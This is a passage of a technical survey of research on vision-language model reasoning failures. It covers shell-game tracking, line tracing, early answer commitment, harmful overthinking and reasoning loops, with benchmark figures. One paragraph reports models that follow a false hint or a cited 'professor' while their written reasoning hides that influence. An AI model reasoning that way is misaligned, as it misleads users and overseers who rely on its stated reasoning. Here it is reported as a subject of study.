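Gemini's written answers support this. They contain the intermediate steps the theorem calls for, with valid updates, but end in near-random guesses because the swaps they list are wrong. Gemini-2.5-Pro was near chance on VET-Bench but scored 56 percent on VideoReasonBench, which also has cup games but marks each swap in them with arrows drawn on the frames. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but this gap is what one would expect if the model can work out the result of a swap once it knows which swap took place.

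More frames don't solve the problem either. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B still scored between 24 and 30 percent on VET-Bench when given larger frames at 16 per second. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers gave 28 to 32 percent.

Liu and Lee also tried to teach Qwen2.5-VL-3B the game by training it on 500 cup videos, with only the final answer as feedback. After 60 passes through the data, it still did no better than guessing. They compare the task to learning whether a number of events is odd or even, which transformers can represent but do not easily learn. In a two-cup game, a viewer who follows all but one of the swaps is no closer to the answer than one who follows none, so training has almost no partial success to build on.

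So the failed training run doesn't show that the network was too shallow, and a later experiment with a different form of feedback confirms that it can handle five swaps.

### Two repairs

Liu and Lee's remedy uses Molmo2, an open model whose developers had trained it extensively to track objects in video. It can write an object's coordinates at half-second intervals when asked to. But when asked where the queen of hearts ended up, it gave only a position, such as "Left", and its accuracy was near random.

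The model learned to write the coordinates first and then the answer. It trained on 300 artificial text examples, without any video, and only the final answers counted towards the training score. After three minutes of training on one GPU, it reached 91 percent accuracy on VET-Bench. The answer follows directly from the last pair of coordinates, so correct tracking leaves hardly any reasoning to do. Most of the remaining errors were sudden jumps in the written path, where the model confused one object with an identical one.

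The repair works less well on the 107 real cup games, where Yang and colleagues measured the same model's accuracy at 32.7 percent, which is chance level.

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) instead changes how information moves through the network. In a standard attention layer, later tokens read what the layer received as input. If the layer works out where the ball is after the first swap, only a higher layer can use that result. Each update therefore needs a higher layer than the last, so the number of layers limits the number of updates. In the modified version of Qwen3.5-4B, the layer stores its output after every two video frames, and the next two frames can read it in the same layer. The number of possible updates then grows with the length of the video.

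Ye and colleagues also trained an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B on the same data. During training, both versions had to name the ball's position after every pair of frames, but in the tests they gave only a single-token answer. When trained without that step-by-step feedback, the modified model stayed at chance, as Liu and Lee's model had.

The table shows accuracy in percent, where chance is 33. In the last two columns, each swap is shown as a separate image, a format taken from an earlier benchmark, MET-Bench.

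| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Images, 10 swaps | Images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 42 | 36.4 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 100 | 34 | 97.6 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 32 | 34.0 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 92 | 78 | 99.0 | 97 |
| Molmo2, written coordinates | 92 | 90 | 70 | 33.6 | 33 |
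| Qwen3.5-4B, trained, unmodified | 100 | 100 | 37 | 91.6 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained, recurrent | 100 | 100 | 91 | 99.6 | 99 |

The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B solved every five-swap video without writing any steps. Since this small model has a fixed depth, fixed depth can't explain why other models fail at that length. On longer games its accuracy fell to chance, and Ye and colleagues found signs of a depth limit. They trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from the model's internal vectors. The first layer where this worked was one attention layer later for about every two additional swaps, and after about ten swaps it didn't work at any layer. In the recurrent model, the position was readable after the fourth attention layer throughout a 100-swap game.

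They conclude that VLMs lack a way to update a state over time, but another of their experiments complicates this. When they trained both the unmodified and the recurrent model only on image sequences, with twice as many of them, the unmodified model scored at least 90 percent on games of up to 30 swaps, some with five cups. A network that needed a new layer for every two swaps couldn't do that with eight attention layers. One that repeatedly merged swaps in pairs might, because 30 swaps take only five rounds of merging. At 50 swaps, longer than any game in its training, the unmodified model dropped to between 20 and 44 percent, although merging those would take only six rounds. Its main weakness may therefore be that it doesn't learn a rule that carries over to longer games, even where its depth might be sufficient. The recurrent model does learn such a rule, since it still scored 84 percent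 at 100 swaps after training on at most 30 in this format.

On general questions from the Perception Test, the recurrent model did worse than the unmodified model given the same training, scoring 76.7 percent against 78.5 percent. The recurrent model was better at questions about the state after an action but 7.7 points worse at putting events in order, probably because newer information overwrites older details.

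### Current models on the shell game

GPT-6 Sol offers the clearest comparison for off-the-shelf models because Ye and colleagues tested it with and without reasoning. On the five-swap cup videos, it scored 30 percent when it answered directly and 84 percent when it could reason first. This is a large change from March. Gemini-3-Pro also reasoned, but it couldn't perceive the swaps well enough for reasoning to help.

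Compounding fits GPT-6 Sol's scores reasonably well. The model solved 99 percent of 10-swap games, which predicts 95 percent for 50-swap games, and it solved 97. On cup videos, it scored 84 percent with five swaps, which predicts 57 percent with 16. It actually scored 78, although the 84 percent comes from only 50 videos and could easily be several points off. GPT-6 Sol also did better on 50 swaps shown as separate images than on 16 swaps shown as continuous movement, so how easily it can see each step evidently matters more than the number of steps.

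Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, loses accuracy much faster than a constant risk of error per swap would predict. It scored 96 percent on cup videos with five swaps, so the formula predicts about 88 percent with 16, but it scored 34. Trouble seeing movement can't be the whole reason, because its score also fell from 97.6 to 40 percent on the image sequences, where the formula predicts 89. In long games, the model may stop listing every swap or lose its place among so many images.

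Real videos are harder than rendered ones, but the best model still gets most of them right. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 107 filmed cup games, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2 percent and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5 percent. GPT-6.1 also solved all of VET-Bench. To check whether it had memorised answers, the researchers mirrored the filmed games left to right, and it still scored 91.3 percent. None of the open models they tested without special training came close.

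For those models, Yang and colleagues used a separate tracking program to number the cups and follow them, so the VLM only has to say which numbered cup the ball was under just after it disappeared. Qwen3-VL-8B then solved all of VET-Bench. When they instead asked it where the ball was at the end of the same numbered video, it scored 28 percent on the cup task. On filmed games, the tracker raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 35.5 to 52.3 percent but lowered GPT-6.1's from 92.5 to 71.0, because the tracking pipeline made mistakes that GPT-6.1 avoids without it.

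### Comparing, searching and following a line

Still images can also require a model to look several times, with each look depending on the last. Berman and Deng (2025) designed three tasks of this kind in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*. In April and May 2025, they tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. A human evaluator scored 100 percent on the main versions of the first two tasks and 99.5 percent on the third.

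The first task is comparison. The model sees an object made of several simple shapes and must say whether the same object appears in a second picture, possibly moved, rotated or resized as a whole. When the objects don't match, one of the parts has shifted relative to the others. No model did significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the parts didn't touch, or when the object kept the same position, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points, but they remained more than 25 points behind the human evaluator.

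The second is a scavenger hunt across a grid of coloured shapes. Each shape has a label, such as "red square", that names the next one to visit, and the model has to give the colour it reaches after two, three or four moves. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than guessing, which gives about 9 percent accuracy. The accuracy of o4-mini clearly fell as the hunt got longer, as expected if each step carries some risk of error. The weaker models' accuracy stayed flat only because they were guessing from the start, so a flat curve can mean either that extra steps are easy or that the model isn't carrying them out.

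In separate checks, o4-mini and two small open models each read the label in the top-left corner correctly 20 times out of 20, so reading the labels was not the obstacle. In the responses that Berman and Deng inspected, all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came in the middle of the search, when it confused a shape with a similar one nearby. A wrong turn can often be detected, since about 30 percent of the other labels name a shape that isn't on the grid. A person who arrived at such a label would suspect an earlier mistake and go back, but Berman and Deng saw no model do this.

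In the third task, the model follows a wire from a numbered port on a circuit board to one of 4 to 10 components. Guessing gives about 14 percent accuracy. Nearly all models improved when every wire had its own colour, which let a model find the component by matching colours at the two ends. When all wires had the same colour, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, at 27 percent.

Berman and Deng also looked at what made a wire hard to trace. When all the wires were the same colour, each additional crossing roughly halved o4-mini's odds of a right answer, but crossings made no clear difference when each wire had its own colour. This would fit o4-mini trying to trace the wire and sometimes taking the wrong branch at a crossing. But with accuracy this low, Berman and Deng couldn't rule out that the strongest models were just guessing in a cleverer way. For most of the other models, crossings had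 no clear effect, which suggests that they weren't tracing at all.

### Newer models and visual paths

The later conference version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also fail its tests. More recent models have improved on some related tasks and very little on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 17 tasks that require repeated looking, such as scanning a whole image for scattered evidence or following connected lines. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had the best model score, at 10.6 percent, and got nothing right on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5 solves about 95 percent of VET-Bench, so success at following cups doesn't carry over to every task that requires repeated looking. In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 68.9 percent on recognising contours and GPT-5.6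 Sol scored 24.6 percent.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) simplified the circuit board task in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*. Their wires never cross, and the model must list the coloured dots along a wire in order, which shows where it leaves the wire. Gemini 3 Flash listed the full sequence correctly 76.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 51.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5 percent. These figures aren't comparable with Berman and Deng's, because one wrong dot makes the whole answer count as wrong.

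The share of correct lists fell with each additional dot. A list with an early mistake stays wrong, so the fall doesn't mean that later dots are harder to find. Between 40 and 54 percent of the errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire, then switched to a neighbouring one and followed it.

To test whether neighbouring lines cause errors, Hong and colleagues drew a single spiral with eight dots, then wound it more tightly while keeping its length the same. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7 to 20.3 percent, Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0 to 48.3, and the open model Kimi-K3's from 91.3 to 8.7. Human accuracy fell from 100 to 98.6 percent. If we treat the eight dots as independent steps, GPT-5.4's accuracy per dot fell from about 99 to 82 percent. Since the number of steps did not change, the whole loss came from each step becoming harder. Doubling the image resolution did not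 substantially restore accuracy.

Experiments on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that the problem begins in the vision encoder. The model traced a lone path perfectly and was still 98 percent accurate with one other path nearby, but its accuracy fell to 28 percent with two. Hong and colleagues then tested what information could be recovered from the encoder's vector for the patch containing the current dot. They could always recover that dot's colour. They could recover the colour of the next dot on the path 57.0 percent of the time with no other path, 48.4 percent with one and 36.6 percent with two. The vector therefore contains less information about where the line goes next when other paths are nearby. Larger encoders from the same model families did little better.

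Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, but most of the other models gained little. GPT-5.4 used an average of 501 reasoning tokens for a loose spiral and 3,443 for a tight one, although both required the same eight steps. The models mostly followed the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but on tight ones they tried to reconstruct its geometry, for example by estimating the centre and sorting the dots by their distance from it. Hong and colleagues asked each model to write general instructions for tracing such a line. The instructions were largely correct and close to those a person had written, but giving them back to the same model barely improved its accuracy.

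## Settling on an answer too early

In early commitment, the model settles on its final answer in the first steps and doesn't revise it, so its chain can be long but shallow. On the umbrella chart, the model would choose 45 in its first line and write the rest of the chain to support it, so deleting everything after that line wouldn't change the answer.

A model's written reasoning alone doesn't reliably show when or why it settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a geometry problem with a false hint that the answer was D, 90 degrees. The model calculated 55 degrees, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose D without mentioning the hint. On another problem, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking derived the right answer, checked it, and then gave a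 different one because the prompt attributed it to a professor.

### Asking for the answer after every step

To find out when models settle on an answer, the researchers interrupted the chains, much as Tian and colleagues did with failed ones. They tested 18 open models from the Qwen and InternVL families, 12 instruction-tuned and 6 reasoning-trained, on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and general science. Each model first wrote a complete chain. The researchers then kept only the first step, added the word "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each option. They repeated this with the first two steps, the first three and so on, and with no chain at all.

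Suppose the umbrella question offers 10, 25, 30 and 45 as options. If 45 is the most probable option throughout, with a probability of 0.5 before the chain, 0.7 after the first step and 0.95 at the end, the model settled on it before writing anything. If 45 is the most probable up to step 2 and 25 is the most probable from step 3 onwards, the commitment step is 3.

The probability of the right option rose along the reasoning chain when the model's final answer was right. When the final answer was wrong, that probability fell, while the probability of the wrong option the model would choose stayed high or kept rising. The two groups diverged within the first few steps. This early timing is the informative result, since some divergence was inevitable once the researchers had sorted the questions by whether the final answer was right.

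The main experiments allowed at most five steps. In a check without that limit, the average commitment steps were as follows, where 0 means before the chain begins:

| Model | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning-trained | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning-trained | 2.00 | 2.31 |

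The reasoning-trained models settled later, but they also write longer chains, so step 4.78 may still be fairly early. Comparing right and wrong answers within one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, is more informative. Its median commitment step was 6 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, so it picked many of its wrong answers almost immediately. The other three models settled slightly earlier on their right answers than on their wrong ones, presumably because easy questions don't take long, so an early answer is not necessarily a sign of error.

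A model can settle on a wrong answer after a reasoning step that adds no information. In one MathVerse problem, two lines cross, angle 1 measures 50 degrees, and the task is to find angle 2. The diagram shows the two angles opposite each other, so angle 2 is also 50 degrees. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose 50 before any reasoning. Its first step only restated that two lines intersect, yet after that step the model favoured 130 and never switched back. It then explained that neighbouring angles add up to 180 degrees, which is true, but these angles aren't neighbours. Finally, it found 130 among the options and treated that as confirmation.

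### What the later steps add

Commitment steps show when a model stops changing its mind, but not whether the chain improved its answers. Truncation accuracy measures this directly. It is the share of questions that the model gets right when it can use only the first $t$ steps of its own chain:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly from the first } t \text{ steps}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

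On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, accuracy rose steadily for the reasoning-trained models as they kept more of the chain of reasoning, but changed much less for the instruction-tuned models. On ScienceQA, most models scored high after very few steps and then stayed level. A flat curve can mean that a model has stopped correcting its errors, but on easy questions the model may have few errors left to correct.

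Accuracy also hides some of the movement, because repaired and spoiled answers cancel out. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues therefore compared each model's answer before the chain with its answer after it, and defined net gain as

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers repaired}}{\text{answers wrong at the start}} - \frac{\text{right answers spoiled}}{\text{answers right at the start}}.$$

Suppose a model starts with the right answer on 40 of 100 questions. Its reasoning chains correct 18 of the 60 wrong answers and make 4 of the 40 right answers wrong. The net gain is 18/60 − 4/40 = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Accuracy rises from 40 to 54 percent, since 40 − 4 + 18 = 54.

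MathVerse has five versions of each problem. All of them include the diagram, but they move more and more of the information out of the text, until in the last version even the question is part of the image. The published counts for Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 problems per version give these results, with accuracy in percent before and after the chain:

| Version of the problem | Instruction-tuned: accuracy | Net gain | Reasoning-trained: accuracy | Net gain |
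|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 62.4 → 77.5 | 0.48 | 29.1 → 70.4 | 0.56 |
| Shorter text | 61.9 → 74.3 | 0.43 | 28.7 → 65.8 | 0.48 |
| Key conditions and question | 56.7 → 68.8 | 0.33 | 28.7 → 64.7 | 0.46 |
| Question only | 58.9 → 68.1 | 0.30 | 29.1 → 61.0 | 0.39 |
| Everything in the image | 35.1 → 57.8 | 0.21 | 24.8 → 58.3 | 0.35 |

Net gain falls in both columns as the problem depends more on the image. Much of the fall comes from answers that changed from right to wrong during the reasoning. For the instruction-tuned model, this happened to 11 percent of the initially right answers with the full text and 31 percent with everything in the image. For the reasoning-trained model, the share rose from 4 to 15 percent.

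The paper's discussion describes the instruction-tuned models differently, with gains that grow towards the image-only version. This model's accuracy does rise more with everything in the image (23 points) than with the full text (15 points), but its net gain doesn't follow that pattern. The two measures can disagree because a model that starts with many wrong answers can gain a lot of accuracy by correcting half of them, even if it also changes a third of its few right answers to wrong ones.

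The reasoning-trained model's higher net gain should also be interpreted with caution. Without a chain, it got 25 to 29 percent of the problems right, close to what guessing among four options would give. It learned to answer after a chain, so its first answers are hardly commitments, and many of the "repairs" may replace a guess with a first real attempt. It also finished 7 points behind the instruction-tuned version on the full-text problems, though the five-step limit may have held it back, since it normally writes more.

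### Why the first answer sticks

A model's own text becomes part of its input, and that may be enough to make it keep an early answer. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about 200 mathematics questions with images and answered them. The researchers then asked it to reason further and answer again, with everything it had written still in its input. The model's probabilities showed some uncertainty in the first round. After one round of rereading its own reasoning, it was almost certain, although it had received no new information. Repeated rounds of answering are an extreme case, but the paper also found that on another benchmark, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence when the reasoning mentioned them more often.

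If the text keeps the model on a wrong answer, the image might still point to the right one. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *The Image Still Has a Say*. They collected multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong after a full chain, and checked which option led before the chain, at each quarter of it, and at the end. In 33.8 percent of these errors, the model committed early, in the sense that the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the halfway point. In the rest, the model settled later or kept switching between options.

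The leads were small at first. Before the chain began, the right option had an average probability of 0.285, against 0.268 for the wrong one. After a quarter of the chain, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. The model may have been very sure on some questions, but these averages suggest that "committed" often describes the order of the options better than the model's confidence.

Pan and colleagues then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and left the reasoning chain unchanged. If an option became less probable without the real image, the image had been supporting that option. The model chose the wrong option even though, at the end of the chain, the real image added 0.074 to the probability of the right option and only 0.015 to that of the wrong one.

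This suggests a fix that leaves the reasoning chain alone and changes only how the model reads it when writing the final answer. Pan and colleagues shifted some of the model's attention from text connected with its current answer to the parts of the image most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the change corrected 7 to 18 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1 to 3 percent of the right ones wrong. Most wrong answers remained, as expected if the image supports the right option only weakly or if the model misread the image.

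### More reasoning on top of a misreading

A larger reasoning budget gives a model more chances to notice an early mistake. Whether it takes them seems to depend on the task. In October 2026, researchers tested this with computer-generated objects, each made of 10 to 15 connected blocks and shown from two opposite sides. They varied the number of reasoning tokens available to Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The two models' average accuracy, in percent, was:

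| Task | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Count the blocks | 37.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Match the object to flat projections | 51.5 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |

A chain of thought works well for counting colours because the model can go through them one by one, adding each to a list if it isn't already there. To count the blocks, the model has to work out how the two views fit together. If it gets that wrong at the start, everything it writes afterwards is about an object that doesn't exist.

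The researchers also annotated 65 reasoning traces by hand, from the best open model on each task and four closed models. Of the 44 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a visual misreading, which the models often built on without correcting. The annotators had only a summary of the reasoning for most of the closed models, so these counts are better evidence that the pattern exists than of exactly how often it occurs.

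The loss of accuracy in block counting may be partly due to the prompt or the switch into reasoning mode, and not just to the length of the chain. The runs with reasoning used a different prompt, which told the model how to break the task down. Nearly all of the loss came between no reasoning and a budget of 1,024 tokens. Quadrupling the budget after that made little difference, and the extra tokens didn't recover the lost accuracy.

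### When an early answer is good enough

Text-only language models produce much of their reasoning after their answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of all reasoning tokens came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time. According to *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), steps after the model commits to an answer seem to have no causal effect on it. Earlier steps looked more useful, since the models often considered one or more other answers with high confidence during them.

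The late steps can still be useful, however. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' later reflection mostly confirmed their first answer to a mathematics problem. Stopping at that first answer cut token use by 29.9 percent but also lowered accuracy by 3.8 percent.

The strongest case for stopping a VLM's reasoning early comes from *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026). The researchers began with a task that does need reasoning, in which an image shows partly hidden red and blue shapes on both sides of a dividing line and the model has to say which side has more red circles. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Four small open models averaged 58.6 percent when they answered directly and 75.5 percent when they reasoned first. When the researchers cut the reasoning chains at several points and asked for an answer, the models could often answer correctly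 well before they would have stopped by themselves.

Xu and colleagues then trained a small detector to recognise that moment. Every 256 tokens, it reads the model's internal vectors and predicts whether an answer given at that point would be right. If the detector's score is high enough, the software ends the chain and asks for the answer. On MMStar, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, this cut the average chain from 1,650 to 345 tokens, a 79.1 percent reduction, and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. On RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs, it cut reasoning tokens by 74.5 percent and raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

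Settling on an answer early does harm only when the answer is wrong and the rest of the model's reasoning fails to correct it.

The gain in accuracy doesn't mean that the late reasoning was harmful. Xu and colleagues limited the models to 6,144 tokens, less than a fifth of what Qwen suggests for most questions to Qwen3.5-4B. Across the four models, 749 of the 6,000 MMStar chains were unfinished at that limit, and stopping early gained 337 right answers on those questions. On the other 5,251 questions, where the model would have finished by itself, stopping early lost 149 more right answers than it gained. Only Gemma-4-12B did better with early stopping on both groups. The other three models got more answers right when they finished their reasoning within the limit than when they were stopped early.

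The detector was also less selective than its design suggests. For the two Qwen models, it stopped about 94 percent of the MMStar chains at the first check. A fixed cut after 256 tokens would have treated nearly all of those questions the same way.

### Losing a right answer

Some models have the opposite problem and abandon an early answer that was right. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They tested five reasoning-trained VLMs on six benchmarks and asked for an answer after every reasoning step. In about 10 percent of cases, the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. VL-Rethinker scored 62.7 percent on MMStar with no reasoning chain and 63.0 percent with its full chain. It would have scored 76.7 percent if it had been stopped each time it first reached the right answer.

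Nobody could do that in practice without already knowing the answer. As in Tian and colleagues' test, the figure also includes some lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't be the main cause, since the problem was more common on free-form questions. Of the questions a model had right at some point, it later got 24 percent of the free-form ones wrong, compared with 11 percent of the multiple-choice ones. That is a reasonable argument against pure chance, although the free-form questions may also have been harder.

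An automated judge looked for the cause in 4,842 of these chains and mostly found new visual errors and faulty logic. Arithmetic errors were never the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. In one example, a model correctly worked out that six bricks were missing from a wall. It then wrote, incorrectly, that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its total to five.

Stopping once the answer has stopped changing is an obvious but flawed remedy. When Caldarella and colleagues ended each chain after the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row, the chains became about half as long, but average accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. The share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10.1 to 18.4 percent. Once a model has settled on an answer, a wrong one is just as stable as a right one. Xu and colleagues' detector avoids this problem in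 principle, because it is trained to predict whether the answer is correct, not whether it is stable.

Developers could also discourage early commitment during training. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning penalty for reasoning chains in which the model is confident too soon. The penalty led to fewer flaws in the reasoning and kept or improved accuracy. The experiments used language models on number puzzles, mathematics and science questions, so they don't show whether the penalty would make a VLM reconsider what it has seen.

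All these ways of stopping early depend on the chain containing a usable answer at some point. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Think Once* that the chains of very small models often don't contain one. On the competition problems of MathVision, Qwen3.5-2B finished 64.5 percent of its chains, and 62.2 percent of the finished ones were right. Because unfinished chains counted as wrong, overall accuracy was 40.1 percent, below the 44.2 percent the model reached by answering directly. With a limit of 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished chains ended, but fewer than a quarter of them gave the right answer.

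Forcing an answer out of such a chain tends to produce a guess. Tan and colleagues instead discard the chain and take a vote among several direct answers, giving more weight to those that a small probe rates as reliable. Their full method also starts with direct answers and reasons only when these don't settle the question. It reached 57.3 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for a variant that forced an answer from the chain.

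## Why reasoning models repeat themselves

A loop can also keep a reasoning chain from reaching an answer. In one example from *AgentVQA* (2026), the VLM GLM-4.1V-Thinking repeatedly wrote that a person in a video was placing another triangle next to a circle. But researchers have identified most of the causes of looping in text-only models, often using mathematics problems. These causes come from how a model learns to write text and then uses its own text as input, so they should apply to VLMs too. Loop rates and remedies still need to be tested on image tasks.

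### An old problem returns

Language models repeated themselves long before they wrote chains of thought. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens each. With greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28 percent of texts written by people. At a temperature of 0.9 the share was 0.66 percent, but it rose steeply at lower temperatures.

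Repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) linked repetition in a model's output to the share of repetitive words in its training text.

Reasoning training made repetition a problem again. Good reasoning often involves restating a fact, checking a result or starting again, and each of these returns the chain to an earlier point. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Phi-4 families mostly looped very little, while related reasoning-trained models looped a lot.

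### Loops on contest mathematics

They tested nine open reasoning-trained models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

This criterion is deliberately strict. When Pipis and colleagues looked instead for a sequence of 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the measured loop rate of one model rose from 30 to 84 percent. Nearly all of the extra responses they inspected contained only harmless repetition, such as a reused formula.

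At temperature 0, every model looped in some responses, and within each family the smaller models looped more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a "student" that learned from reasoning chains written by its "teacher", QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, while the teacher looped in 4 percent. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from something it failed to learn.

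Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept writing that they would present it in plain text, so a loop doesn't always mean that the model can't solve the problem.

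### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe one cause as a kind of risk aversion. At some points in a solution, the right next step is hard to learn, but an easy step that returns to earlier work is available. On the umbrella chart, the easy step might be to reread Tuesday's bar.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows what happens in an extreme case. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step $a_i$. In every situation, the training data take the right step with probability $1-p$ and the same easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them. The best it can do is

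$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n},$$

where $q_0$ is the probability it gives the easy step and $q_i$ the probability it gives each of the $n$ hard ones.

The proof starts from the quantity that training minimises, the average negative log-probability of the steps in the data:

$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i.$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, this loss is smallest when each probability equals the overall frequency of its step. The easy step has frequency $p$. Each hard step occurs only in its own kind of situation, which makes up $1/n$ of all situations, and occurs there with probability $1-p$, so its frequency is $(1-p)/n$.

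When $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the right step has probability 0.7 in the training data, so a perfect learner using greedy decoding would always go forward. A learner that can't tell the five right steps apart gives each of them 0.7/5 = 0.14 but still gives the step back 0.3, so it steps back under greedy decoding. If this returns the model to the same point with the same probabilities, it will step back every time.

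The learner still gives the forward steps 70 percent of the probability in total, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely step. Three indistinguishable forward steps are enough to cause the problem, because each gets about 0.23, less than the remaining 0.3. With only two, each would get 0.35 and the model would go forward, though it would pick the wrong step half the time.

### The star-graph experiment

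The probabilities of real reasoning steps aren't known, so Pipis and colleagues built a task with known probabilities. They trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to find its way through a star-shaped network. A start point leads to a hub, from which five paths of equal length lead to five end points. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start point and one end point as the goal, and must write a walk from the start to the goal. The points get new random labels each time. Each move in the training walks goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

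Most moves are easy to learn, because every point except the hub has at most one way forward. At the hub, the model has to work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Earlier research had shown that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this choice, even though they are large enough to represent the solution.

At temperature 0, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the hub, as the proposition predicts. It reached the goal in only 5.48 percent of the tests, compared with 20 percent for picking a path at random. On networks with shorter paths, where training did find the solution, the model rarely looped and was almost always right.

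Pipis and colleagues then trained smaller models on a version with the shorter paths. With 12 layers, the model never jumped back from the hub at temperature 0. With two layers it did so about 10 times per walk, and with one layer about 53 times. A lack of capacity can therefore make a step hard to learn too, which may be why small reasoning-trained models loop more than large ones. (After a reader pointed out an error in how these experiments handled padding, Pipis and colleagues retrained the models. Some figures changed, but the main conclusions did not.)

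### What temperature changes

A higher temperature makes the model less likely to step back. With the probabilities from the example, a model at temperature 1 steps back 30 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Stepping back then has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09, and the five forward steps together have 5 × 0.14² = 0.098, so the model steps back 48 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it steps back 90 percent of the time.

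But the five forward steps remain equally likely at every temperature, so the model still takes the right path only one time in five when it leaves the hub. In the experiment, raising the temperature shortened the loops but raised accuracy to only about 20 percent.

The model did better when the training walks included wrong turns, because it could then learn to return from a dead end and try another path. At temperature 1 it reached the goal in about 72 percent of the tests, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker3's loops on the AIME problems largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but its reasoning chains stayed substantially longer than its teacher's. A developer who measures only loops could wrongly conclude that a higher temperature has solved the problem.

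### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the star-graph task, each training walk takes a random one of the five paths on every visit to the hub, follows it to the end, and returns to the start if it hasn't reached the goal. The model only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2. It came close, but gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others.

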